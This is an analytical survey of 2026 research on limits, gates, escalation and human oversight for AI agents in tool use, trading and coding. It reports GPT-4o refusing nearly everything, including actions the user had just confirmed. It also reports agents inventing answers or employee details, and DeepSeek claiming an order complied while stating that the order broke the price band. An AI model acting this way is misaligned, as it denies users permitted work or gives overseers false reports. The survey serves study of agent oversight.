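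The gate makes three checks. It rejects a call if a required field is missing. It confirms the state of the system, for example that a server is running again after a restart. It also uses a separate language model to check whether the user has approved this particular action. The table shows the share of hazards blocked, followed by the number of safe tasks completed, for four of the seven models.

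| | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 19 of 24 | 83%, 1 of 24 | 90%, 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 7 of 24 | 76%, 2 of 24 | 90%, 19 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 11 of 24 | 82%, 15 of 24 | 91%, 22 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 22 of 24 | 63%, 20 of 24 | 87.5%, 18 of 24 |

Both studies tested GPT-4o. In ToolEmu, the instruction to quit doubled its safety score and reduced its helpfulness by about a quarter. In the other study, a gentler instruction made it refuse almost everything, including actions the user had just confirmed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more safe tasks with the same instruction, so an operator can't predict the effect without testing each model.

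Across all seven models, the gate blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazards and let through 75% to 92% of safe tasks. Some of the recovered work may not be due to the gate, because the prompt in that condition also included an instruction to go ahead without asking again if the user had already confirmed, and every safe scenario contained a confirmation. That instruction can't explain the blocked hazards, since it would, if anything, reduce blocking. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the safe-task rate by about four percentage points.

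### Asking about hidden gaps

Stopping wastes the work already done if a single question would have solved the problem. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask in such cases. It uses 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve in their original form. People then removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. For example, one database task is to count the "quick" pit stops in motor races, but "quick" is not defined. The agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool gives the answer if the agent's question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

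Most of the gaps become visible only when the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

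Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 44%. An agent that asks only two questions, each resolving a different gap, has 100% precision and 40% recall, and scores 57%. One that asks five questions and resolves four gaps scores 80%. All three agents would fail the task, because each left at least one gap unresolved.

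Ask-F1 doesn't depend on what a question or a mistake costs. If each question takes $5 worth of someone's time, the agent that asked 50 questions cost $250. That would be a lot for a small job but worth paying to prevent a $10,000 error.

The next table gives the April 2026 results. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The number before each arrow is the pass rate with full information, and the number after the arrow is the pass rate when the model had to decide whether to ask.

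| | Database tasks passed | Software tasks passed | Gaps resolved (database) | Questions on target (database) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 38% | 69% → 12% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 34% | 88% → 7% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% → 17% | 64% → 2% | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% → 5% | 72% → 3% | 15% | 25% |

These falls make the agents look worse at asking than they are, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 62% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical database task 0.62⁴ = 15% of the time. It would succeed at least once in three attempts about 38% of the time, which matches Claude's pass rate. The same rough calculation also matches Gemini's pass rate of 34%, but its results for the GPT models are much too low. Requiring agents to find every gap is realistic for a database query, where one wrong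 definition makes the answer wrong.

### Different ways of not asking

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found that each model family had a different pattern of failure. The GPT models mostly failed to detect missing information. They asked only one or two questions per database task and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. Given a request for "mentorship" badges, GPT-5.4 Pro dropped the word and searched for any badge. These models failed in much the same ways whether or not they had someone to ask.

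Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem without resolving it. It used two to five times as many tokens as the other models, and it was the only one that sometimes wrote that a task was impossible, though it then submitted an answer anyway. In a summary for their company, Scale AI, Elfeki and colleagues report that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, which are runs where the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That figure represents nine of 20 runs in which Claude had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, it happened in eight of 20.

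Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, between six and seven on average, but more than half missed the gaps, often because they were too broad. On software tasks, it asked fewer than three. The share of Claude's questions that were on target fell from 62% on database tasks to 28% on software tasks. These changes suggest that an operator should test a model on the work it will do, although Elfeki and colleagues regard the models' questioning habits as stable properties.

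Lowering the threshold for asking might help a model that detects problems without reporting them, but it would do little for one that fails to detect them.

### When to hand over

An agent can also notice its uncertainty correctly and still apply the wrong threshold for acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds eight models use when nobody specifies one. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Before each prediction, the prompt included a rule of thumb with its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got the loan. The model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

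Every model handed over fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's choices and found the accuracy at which the model would hand over half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows how much worse than a referral an error would have to be to justify that threshold, according to the optimal-threshold formula.

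| | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 referrals |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 referrals |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 referrals |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 referrals |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 referrals |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 referrals |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would hand over most cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a company switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini for better predictions, its agent could start acting on many cases it used to hand over.

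When the models were not told their accuracy, the researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed cases over. These estimates were only weakly related to the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were 97% accurate and still preferred to hand cases over. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on some groups of cases and overestimated it by 27 on others.

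They then specified that an error was four times as bad as a referral, which makes the right threshold 75%. Without this information, Qwen3.5-9B had made the right choice 62% of the time. Stating the ratio raised the figure to 64%, and letting the model reason at length left it at 62%, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the ratio, 73% with more reasoning and 87% with both. Apparently a model has to be told the ratio and also have room to work out what it implies.

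Fine-tuning had a larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that take the accuracy from the prompt and apply the escalation rule step by step. The trained model made the right choice essentially every time, even on movie recommendations, which it hadn't trained on.

Without the accuracy in the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, mainly because the choice is obvious when errors are extremely costly. At a cost ratio of 4, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So the training taught the model to apply the escalation rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. An operator who already knows the accuracy could apply the rule with one line of ordinary code.

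### Whether training can teach judgment

Elfeki and colleagues make a stronger claim for training, because their agents had to find the gaps themselves. They trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus equal to the share of gaps found. On unseen tasks, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points for databases and 17 for software. The model also passed more tasks. Training on either kind of task alone improved its questions on the other. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself.

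Another possible explanation is that a model learns to expect something missing whenever it has a tool for asking. Every task in HiL-Bench, in training and in testing, has at least three gaps, and every agent gets a tool for asking about them. That expectation would carry over from databases to software just as well as real judgment would.

The reward also encourages asking even when a question is unlikely to find a gap. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, or 0.55 in total, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. In an office where most requests are complete, an agent that asks this readily might ask many needless questions.

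The benchmark doesn't reveal everything to the model, though. The people who prepared the tasks couldn't use obvious placeholders such as "TODO", and the model's questions became more precise and more successful with training. A hint alone isn't enough either. Cheng and colleagues told their models that a tool might be missing and what to reply if it was, but the best single model still missed almost a quarter of the cases.

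There is fairly good evidence that training can change how often agents ask questions and how well they target them, but much weaker evidence that it teaches agents to recognize what they don't know. A direct test would be to give the trained model the original tasks with nothing removed and count its questions. Elfeki and colleagues don't report doing this, and they tested on only 30 tasks of each type.

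### Which failures a limit could catch

Some of these failures would have been easy to stop from outside the agent. The $5 million transfers failed because the account held too little money, which worked like a hard external limit. Other failures would have needed a more specific rule, and some would have got past any limit an operator could write.

| Failure | A limit that could help | What would still get through |
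|---|---|---|
| A $5 million transfer | A cap on the amount | Wrong transfers below the cap |
| A $500 transfer without verification | A gate that requires a record of the verification | A transfer that passes verification but is still a mistake |
| A flight cancelled before the agent could rebook | A rule that the agent must secure the new seat first | Harmful sequences that nobody thought of |
| Bitcoin sent to one of two possible addresses | Human approval for irreversible transfers | A wrong address that the human also accepts |
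| A bonus for one of two employees called Sarah | A gate that requires an employee number | A number that the agent guessed |
| Working on without a necessary tool | A cap on tokens | An invented answer |
| "Quick" pit stops counted with a made-up cutoff | None | The whole error |

The refund agent's cap on amounts would not stop the $500 transfers if it allowed $500. To stop them, the operator needs a rule about what must happen before a transfer, like the conditions on sequences of actions in Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope. Such a rule works well for bank transfers and flights because anyone setting up the agent could foresee the danger.

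In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's study, a user asks for a $500 bonus for "Sarah", a name two employees share. The payment tool requires an employee number and a reason, and the user gave neither. The gate can catch these gaps because the tool's specification lists the fields, but it can do so reliably only if the agent leaves them blank. If the agent picks one of the Sarahs and makes up a reason, the request passes a check for empty fields and the tool pays the $500.

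A gate often has no action to block, and a limit on tool calls has no effect on an agent that answers from memory. In 132 of the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain, the agent only had to produce a report or an analysis. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 runs in which a model had carried on with an impossible task and still seemed to reach the right answer. In 91 of them, the model had gone straight to an answer.

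The pit-stop question is the hardest case. The agent has permission to read the database, and its query is valid and changes no data. A gate could reject a wrong cutoff for "quick" only if someone had already specified the right one, and then the requirement wouldn't be missing. Either the agent has to recognize that "quick" is undefined, or a person has to question the answer later. The person may have no reason to, because the query runs normally and returns a plausible number.

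## Experiments with limits on AI trading agents

Gates suit trading better than they suit the pit-stop question, because software can check the price, quantity and account behind every order. Several 2026 studies ran language models in simulated markets and tested enforced limits, written instructions or both.

### A gate and a one-sentence reminder

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 two legitimate jobs on a simulated exchange. One was to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply. The other was market making, or offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model saw the market, its own open orders and the reasons for any rejections, then sent new orders.

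Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and some sessions had one of two gates. The stricter gate rejected orders that were too large, that would trade against the agent's own waiting order, or that would put the agent's waiting orders at more than two prices on either the buy or the sell side. It also capped the total quantity waiting on each side. A detector then searched each session's orders for suspicious patterns.

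Neither model triggered an alert on the buying job. Every alert in market making came from a self-trade, where the agent's new order matched its own earlier one. Self-trades leave the agent's holdings unchanged but make a market look busier than it is.

| | Sonnet: sessions with a self-trade | Sonnet: lots traded | Haiku: sessions with a self-trade | Haiku: lots traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no reminder | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
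| Reminder only | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Gate only | 0 of 30 | 18.1 | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Both | 0 of 30 | 18.7 | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder removed most of Sonnet's self-trades with no detectable loss of business, so it helped more than reminders had helped the student traders in Konstanz. Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder reduced its trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

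The gate stopped all self-trades, but it also reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15% on average. Most of that reduction probably had nothing to do with self-trades, since 63 of the gate's 89 rejections came from the rule about price levels and only 16 from the rule against self-trading. An operator who cared only about self-trades could have used a much narrower gate.

Short sessions can also understate how much a gate reduces trading. Nandi and colleagues ran a rule-based market maker under a gate that suspends accounts for cancelling too many orders. The market maker lost about 14% of its volume in 12-minute sessions and 75% in one-hour sessions, because the suspensions kept recurring.

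### What zero alerts can show

The zeros in the table are partly a result of how the gate and the detector are designed. The detector raises an alert when the same account is both buyer and seller, and the gate rejects any order that would make this happen, so the alert can't appear while the gate is working, however badly the agent behaves. Similarly, a refund agent with a $500 cap will never have a $600 refund on its record, no matter how often it tries to make one.

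Rejected orders are a better guide to the agent's own conduct. By that measure, the gate doesn't seem to have made Sonnet more careful. The model submitted 16 orders that would have been self-trades in its 60 gated sessions, while 12 of its 60 ungated sessions contained a self-trade.

Nandi and colleagues prove that a second alert can't appear either. It requires an account's waiting orders to reach three times the normal market quantity, and the gate caps them at twice that quantity. Zero alerts also don't rule out problems that the detector can't recognize, and limits on single orders can miss harm spread over many orders.

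Even the sessions labeled "no gate" had a limit of 100 lots on the account's worst-case position. The experiment therefore compares more limits with fewer, and can't show what an agent would do without any limits.

### Trading with and without a position limit

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, removed the position limit, which caps the share of a portfolio that one asset may take up. The experiments use a testbed called TradeArena, where software normally reduces any request that exceeds the limit. The first two rows below come from a simple rule-based agent and the last two from unnamed language models making 52 weekly decisions.

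| | Return with limit | Return without | Largest fall with limit | Largest fall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated prices, 30 runs | 41% | 47% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Historical prices, 2021–2026 | 14% | 8% | 37% | 51% |
| Language model A | −31% | −17% | 38% | 40% |
| Language model B | −10% | −9% | 28% | 32% |

With the limit, the largest fall from a peak was smaller in every row, but the return was lower in three of the four. This agrees with the evidence from humans that limits shrink losses more reliably than they improve decisions. However, each language model result comes from a single run, and each model saw reports of its own past rejections, so its later decisions differed with and without the limit.

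The protection was also less consistent than the table suggests. Xue divided the five years of historical prices into four overlapping two-year periods. The limit reduced the largest fall in the first two periods and slightly increased it in the last two. A cap on each asset doesn't cap the whole portfolio's losses. With three assets and the default cap of 35% on each, an agent can still invest everything it has.

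The limit did catch some strange requests. In an experiment with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 repeatedly requested allocations totaling 160% of the portfolio for the two classes of Alphabet shares, whose prices move almost identically. In one case, the software cut the total to 9.5%. GPT-5.5 had justified each class separately, citing its recent price rise. The limit also treated the classes as separate stocks, so it kept their combined share small only because it was tight.

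### False risk reports

TradeArena also reports to the agent how often the software has cut or blocked its requests. Xue tested the effect of false reports by telling three models in their prompts that they had repeatedly broken risk limits and had orders rejected, although their actual records were less serious.

All three models responded by asking for smaller positions late in the run, with reductions of about 4% for GPT-5.5, 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude each lost about nine percentage points more than with true reports, while Gemini lost slightly less.

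The smaller positions are better evidence than the returns. Gemini lost 31% in one set of results and 20% in another, although it received true reports on the same task in both. A nine-point difference between single runs could therefore be chance.

Xue didn't test a false report of safety, which would be more dangerous than a false alarm. Either false report can change only what the agent requests. Separate software applies the position limit, so the limit still holds as long as nobody has falsified the records the software reads.

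### A written mandate over 200 days

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI trading agents keep following an instruction, such as to preserve a client's capital, over 200 simulated trading days. Each of the 18 models managed cash and a single stock under one of three written mandates. The cautious mandate had a target of 100% cash, the balanced one 50% and the aggressive one 20%. Some agents received the mandate once, at the start, and others received it again before every decision.

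In a flat market, agents given the mandate once ended up an average of 39 percentage points from their target. They were stable for the first 100 days and then drifted further away. Repeating the mandate reduced the average distance to 34 points, which is still poor for an instruction the agents had just read. In a crash, repeating it reduced the portfolio's largest fall from 26% to 23%.

Safder and colleagues report that the crash gap between the two groups grew 4.4 times from the first quarter of the simulation to the last, and they take this as a sign that the mandate was losing its influence. But a fixed difference between two agents would also produce a growing gap. If one agent always holds 60% in shares and the other 50%, their losses differ by half a percentage point when the price is down 5%, and by two and a half points, five times as much, when it is down 25%.

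Their explanation is also uncertain. They argue that market information builds up in the prompt and crowds out the mandate, yet they describe the agent that gets the mandate only once as "stateless", deciding from its instructions and the current day's data. If so, nothing builds up in its prompt. The late drift in flat markets is better evidence that the mandate's influence fades, but an agent that kept buying a few shares at a time would drift as well.

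The effect of repetition depended heavily on the mandate. In flat markets, it brought cautious agents closer to their target in 17 of the 18 models, balanced agents in 11 and aggressive agents in only two. Reminding aggressive agents to trade decisively made them trade when they had no reason to.

In a speculative bubble, repetition lowered the share of decisions that agreed with the stock's true value from 86% to 78%. This measure counts an agent as wrong for holding only cash when the stock is cheap, but the cautious mandate requires the agent to do so. Some of the drop may therefore come from agents following the mandate.

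### Quoting a rule and breaking it

An agent can also break a rule that it has just stated correctly. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models $100,000 of simulated money and the trading rules of several markets, and had ordinary code check every order. In one session based on Chinese rules, a stock had risen from $102.30 to $118.10, and the rules didn't allow trades more than 10% away from the previous close. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule.

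The software rejected the order. It found a second breach because the model had bought 100 of the shares that day, and the rules prohibited selling them until the next day. This breach was partly excusable because the prompt didn't show when the model had bought its shares. Software that checks orders against the full account can enforce rules that the agent lacks the information to follow.

Among newer models, the software rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3 for such mistakes, averaged over sessions. These averages count a session with no orders as having no rejections, and GPT-6 Astra placed none in about 42% of its sessions. Counting only sessions with at least one order gives roughly 15% for GPT-6 Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi K3, so GPT-6 Astra's apparent lead came from the sessions in which it placed no orders.

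Luo and colleagues also asked models to check recorded orders. When Claude Fable could read the trader's explanation, it was more likely to approve an order that the software had rejected. An instruction to check the rules explicitly reduced this error. An operator who uses a language model to approve orders may therefore want to hide the agent's reasoning from that model, at least for rules that depend only on the order and the account.

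In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) relied on the agents to comply with limits themselves. Five models traded simulated money at live market prices for 30 days, with hard rules and softer preferences written into their instructions. GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of only 68% on the hard rules. It still earned 5.7%, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, so profits alone would not have shown that DeepSeek-V3.2 satisfied the rules much better overall.

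An agent that judges its own compliance could also make the opposite mistake and trade to fix a breach that does not exist. A gate might not stop this, because the unnecessary trade could be within every limit.

### Five constraints outside the prompt

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe an agent whose language model never controls the risk limits. The agent, called Raven-Agent, trades on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The model estimates the event's probability, and ordinary code chooses the size of the bet and applies five constraints:

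- a cap on the amount of each trade
- a cap on the total amount in open positions
- a cap on all contracts related to the same event
- a stop-loss that closes a position after it has lost a set fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions after the account has fallen a set percentage from its peak.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each of real money and capped their bets at 15% of the account per market. The cap did not limit the total staked on related bets, so seven of them could use up an entire account while each stayed within the cap. One model lost 9% of its account in one afternoon when several related positions settled against it together.

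All six models lost between 16% and 31% in 57 days on the exchange Kalshi. The cap prevented any one bet from ruining them but couldn't prevent a long run of bad bets. Wang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that models often ignore risk guidance in their prompts. *Prediction Arena* doesn't report how often the models followed that guidance, so it can't support the claim.

Raven-Agent still relies on the model's probability for the size of its bets. If p is the model's probability, q the price and W the money available, the basic stake is

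stake = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W.

With $1,000 available and a price of 60 cents, the stake is $62.50 if the model estimates a probability of 70%. If the true probability is 60%, the right stake is zero, and the caps limit the loss from the model's error.

Wang and colleagues tested different betting rules on a small archive of the agent's past forecasts. Betting $10 on every forecast that seemed favorable lost 10.7% of the money staked. Spreading the same total in proportion to the model's expected advantage lost 55.5%, because the largest bets went to forecasts that were confidently wrong. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%.

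The full system made 15.9%. It filtered out 16 of the 58 trades and used the formula above to size the rest, so stakes that depend on the model's estimates aren't always harmful. But the filter rejected trades with low-confidence forecasts as well as those with stale prices or excessive exposure, and nobody tested these criteria separately. The replay also held every position to the end, so it never used the stop-loss. With only 42 trades, a few lucky bets could account for much of the profit.

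*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a written mandate. Before trading starts, the system turns the mandate into numerical limits. For example, "conservative" becomes at most 5% in any company, at most 30 companies and at least 10% in cash. Code then adjusts every portfolio the model proposes until it meets these limits.

A mandate in this form can't fade over 200 days, but the client's description can be translated wrongly. OpenPM's conservative portfolio may hold up to 90% in shares, while the cautious agents in FinPersona-Bench were supposed to hold none. If a client's description is unclear or contradictory, the system uses its "balanced" setting, which allows twice as much in one company, and a very cautious client might not want that.

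### Limits, instructions and measured confidence

Most of these experiments compare a limit with an instruction, a limit with no limit, or a single instruction with a repeated one. They show that instructions can help but are unreliable, and that code can enforce a precise rule regardless of what the agent believes. They don't compare limits with self-assessment, because a model that follows a reminder hasn't necessarily estimated its chance of being right.

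The archive of prediction-market forecasts comes closest to testing self-assessment, since the model's probabilities determined some of the stakes. But those probabilities were badly calibrated, and nobody corrected them using earlier results before betting. The 55.5% loss is a reason not to trust raw confidence, though a corrected estimate might do much better.

Prediction markets would suit the direct test proposed earlier for human traders, because every contract eventually settles. One group of agents would have a fixed cap and the other a confidence-based limit. Researchers could use each agent's settled bets to correct its confidence estimates before relying on them. An archive of 58 trades is far too small to show which method better limits the largest loss.

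### From simulated markets to real ones

A gate that rejects self-trades will also reject them in a real market, provided it has access to all of the account's orders. The simulated percentages are less likely to hold there. Nandi and colleagues compared their simulator's standard price movements with one day of data on five Nasdaq stocks, and the real prices were two to four times as volatile from minute to minute. In ReguSim, the market fills every permitted order completely, and the agent's trading never affects the price.

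Assumptions like these can matter more than the limit being tested. On the same five years of historical prices, Xue's rule-based agent returned 14% when orders could be delayed, rejected or partly filled, and 97% when nearly all of them went through easily. Removing the position limit changed the result by only six percentage points. Live trading fleets avoid this problem, but their operators can't rerun the same week without the limit to see what difference it made.

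## Records of agents in real use

The DX Research Group builds AI agents that trade cryptocurrency for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) reports on two fleets that the group built and ran. The first fleet's 3,505 accounts traded users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second fleet had more than 500 agents and ran from June to August. Most of its accounts traded $10,000 of paper money at live prices.

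The second fleet traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and let a trader borrow to take a larger position. Users set sliders for risk, trading frequency and other preferences, and described a strategy in their own words. The results on leverage and automatic exits come from this fleet. Nearly all its active agents ran on one model, Qwen3.7-plus.

The system's builders reported unfavorable results despite having a reason to make it look good. The second fleet lost $217,000 in its first seven weeks, after adjusting for changing fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for human customers of the same exchange.

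### Leverage that ignored the market

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving in the previous 24 hours. In the table, the swing in the stake is the typical hourly price move multiplied by the leverage.

| Market | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Swing in the stake | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
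| Calmest | 0.31% | 5× | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5× | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5× | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5× | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5× | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5× | 8.8% | 4.3% |

Agents in the most volatile markets would have had to cut their leverage to about 0.9× to keep their risk at the level of the group in the least volatile markets. They left it at 5× and tended to take larger positions in the more volatile assets. The leverage came mostly from the users' settings. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4×, and when a user's strategy specified a figure, the agents followed it closely. A cap of 5× would still have allowed the typical position in every group. A cap that tightened as volatility rose would have worked better, but someone would have to estimate the volatility.

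An exchange liquidates a position, closing it by force, when losses have used up most of the stake. The 205 liquidations made up 3.2% of the positions but 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and had the frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 128 of the liquidations. These figures imply that roughly 18% of that group's positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all the others. An operator could have found the group in the records and lowered its limits without asking the agents anything.

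### Agents that stated the danger

The group also instructed agents to calculate and state their liquidation distance before opening a position. This is how far the price could move against them before liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Liquidation followed in 5.8% of cases where the agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of cases where it had not.

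The calculation didn't necessarily cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents mostly stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. They also report that these agents chose the same position sizes as the others, so the extra liquidations must have come from something else, such as the choice of asset. But the agents had calculated the relevant number and still didn't take smaller positions.

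Other software could detect some of the risk. A statistical model using 25 simple features predicted liquidation with an AUROC of 0.82. Flagging the 10% of positions it rated riskiest would have caught 57 of the 205 liquidations, while random flagging would have caught about 20. A small language model that read the agent's screen and its order caught 71. Barton and colleagues call that improvement provisional. The improvement appeared only when the model had read the order, so the method would suit a gate that checks finished orders. Such a gate would also stop many harmless trades, because about 89% of the positions the language model flagged did not end in liquidation.

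### A stop and a target on every position

The most useful control that Barton and colleagues measured was a *bracket*, a pair of automatic exits set when a position opens. One closes the position after a 2% loss and the other after a 4% gain. The bracket improved the result by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57.

The improvement averaged 717 basis points on the 205 liquidated positions and 16.6 on the other 6,195. Weighting each figure by its share of the positions gives

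(205 × 717 + 6,195 × 16.6) / 6,400 ≈ 23 + 16 = 39.

About 60% of the gain came from avoiding liquidations. The rest came from ordinary positions, where agents often failed to keep their profits. In 43% of all positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within 24 hours, yet about half of those positions closed at a loss. The student traders in Konstanz had a similar weakness, and automatic sales helped them too.

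The gain appears to come from a replay of recorded positions. Barton and colleagues compared 16 exit rules on the same trades, but don't describe randomly assigning brackets to live positions. The only result they call cleanly causal is the effect of showing agents a list of the three assets that had risen most. The agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out.

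A replay can't show how an agent would have traded after an earlier exit. The paper accounts also filled every order at the current price, without the slippage that can affect a real stop in a fast market, which makes the bracket look better than it would be in practice. But the paper accounts liquidated positions about half as readily as the real exchange would, so the bracket might prevent more liquidations with real money.

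None of the 16 exit rules made the agents profitable. The best one lost about 0.1% per position, although the interval around that estimate included a small profit. Like the leverage caps on human traders, the bracket reduced losses without making the trading profitable.

### Settings that didn't hold

The bracket works only if the system places it. In one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their stop. Each position opened first and its stop was requested separately, so a failed stop request left the agent with an unprotected position. Barton and colleagues want a single operation that either opens a position with its stop or doesn't open it.

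The frequency slider had a different problem. In the second fleet, agents traded far more often than the slider indicated if the user's written strategy demanded it. The slider limited trading more in the first fleet, where insistent text raised the share of turns in which the least active agents traded from about 1.5% to 4%, but the slider still restrained them. A user could not have told from the two sliders which was the firmer limit.

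### When coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents provide much more data on self-assessment in real use, because they can stop and ask the user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

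This suggests that Claude has some sense of which tasks are hard. It doesn't show that Claude stops on the tasks it would otherwise get wrong, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. Many of the stops had little to do with doubt. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In some of those cases, Claude must have failed to ask when it should have.

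As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. New users let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this rises to more than 40%. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%.

Watching works well when a mistake is slow or easy to reverse. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an operator required approval for every irreversible action, a person would have to review about eight actions in a thousand. However, the figure depends on Claude's own classification of the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering. Mistakes may be harder to reverse in office work, because an email to a customer can't be unsent, while a programmer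 can usually undo a change to code.

### What an approval is worth

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command that might do harm. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

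The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, so users with more at stake might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. But the decline within a session is what we would expect from people who see too many harmless warnings, like the Citigroup staff who forwarded none of their 284 alerts.

These figures change the calculation of when an agent should escalate. The basic rule assumed that a person always gets the case right. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a fraction r of the bad actions and never blocks a good one. Escalating now prevents the loss in only that fraction of the bad cases, so it is worthwhile when

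c_l < r × (1 − p) × c_w

or, rearranged,

p < 1 − c_l / (r × c_w).

As before, p is the agent's chance of being right, c_l is the cost of a referral and c_w is the cost of an error. The table uses the costs from the earlier example, $5 for a referral and $50 for an error.

| Bad actions the reviewer catches | Escalate when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 17% | 41% |
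| 13.6% | 26% |
| 5% | never |

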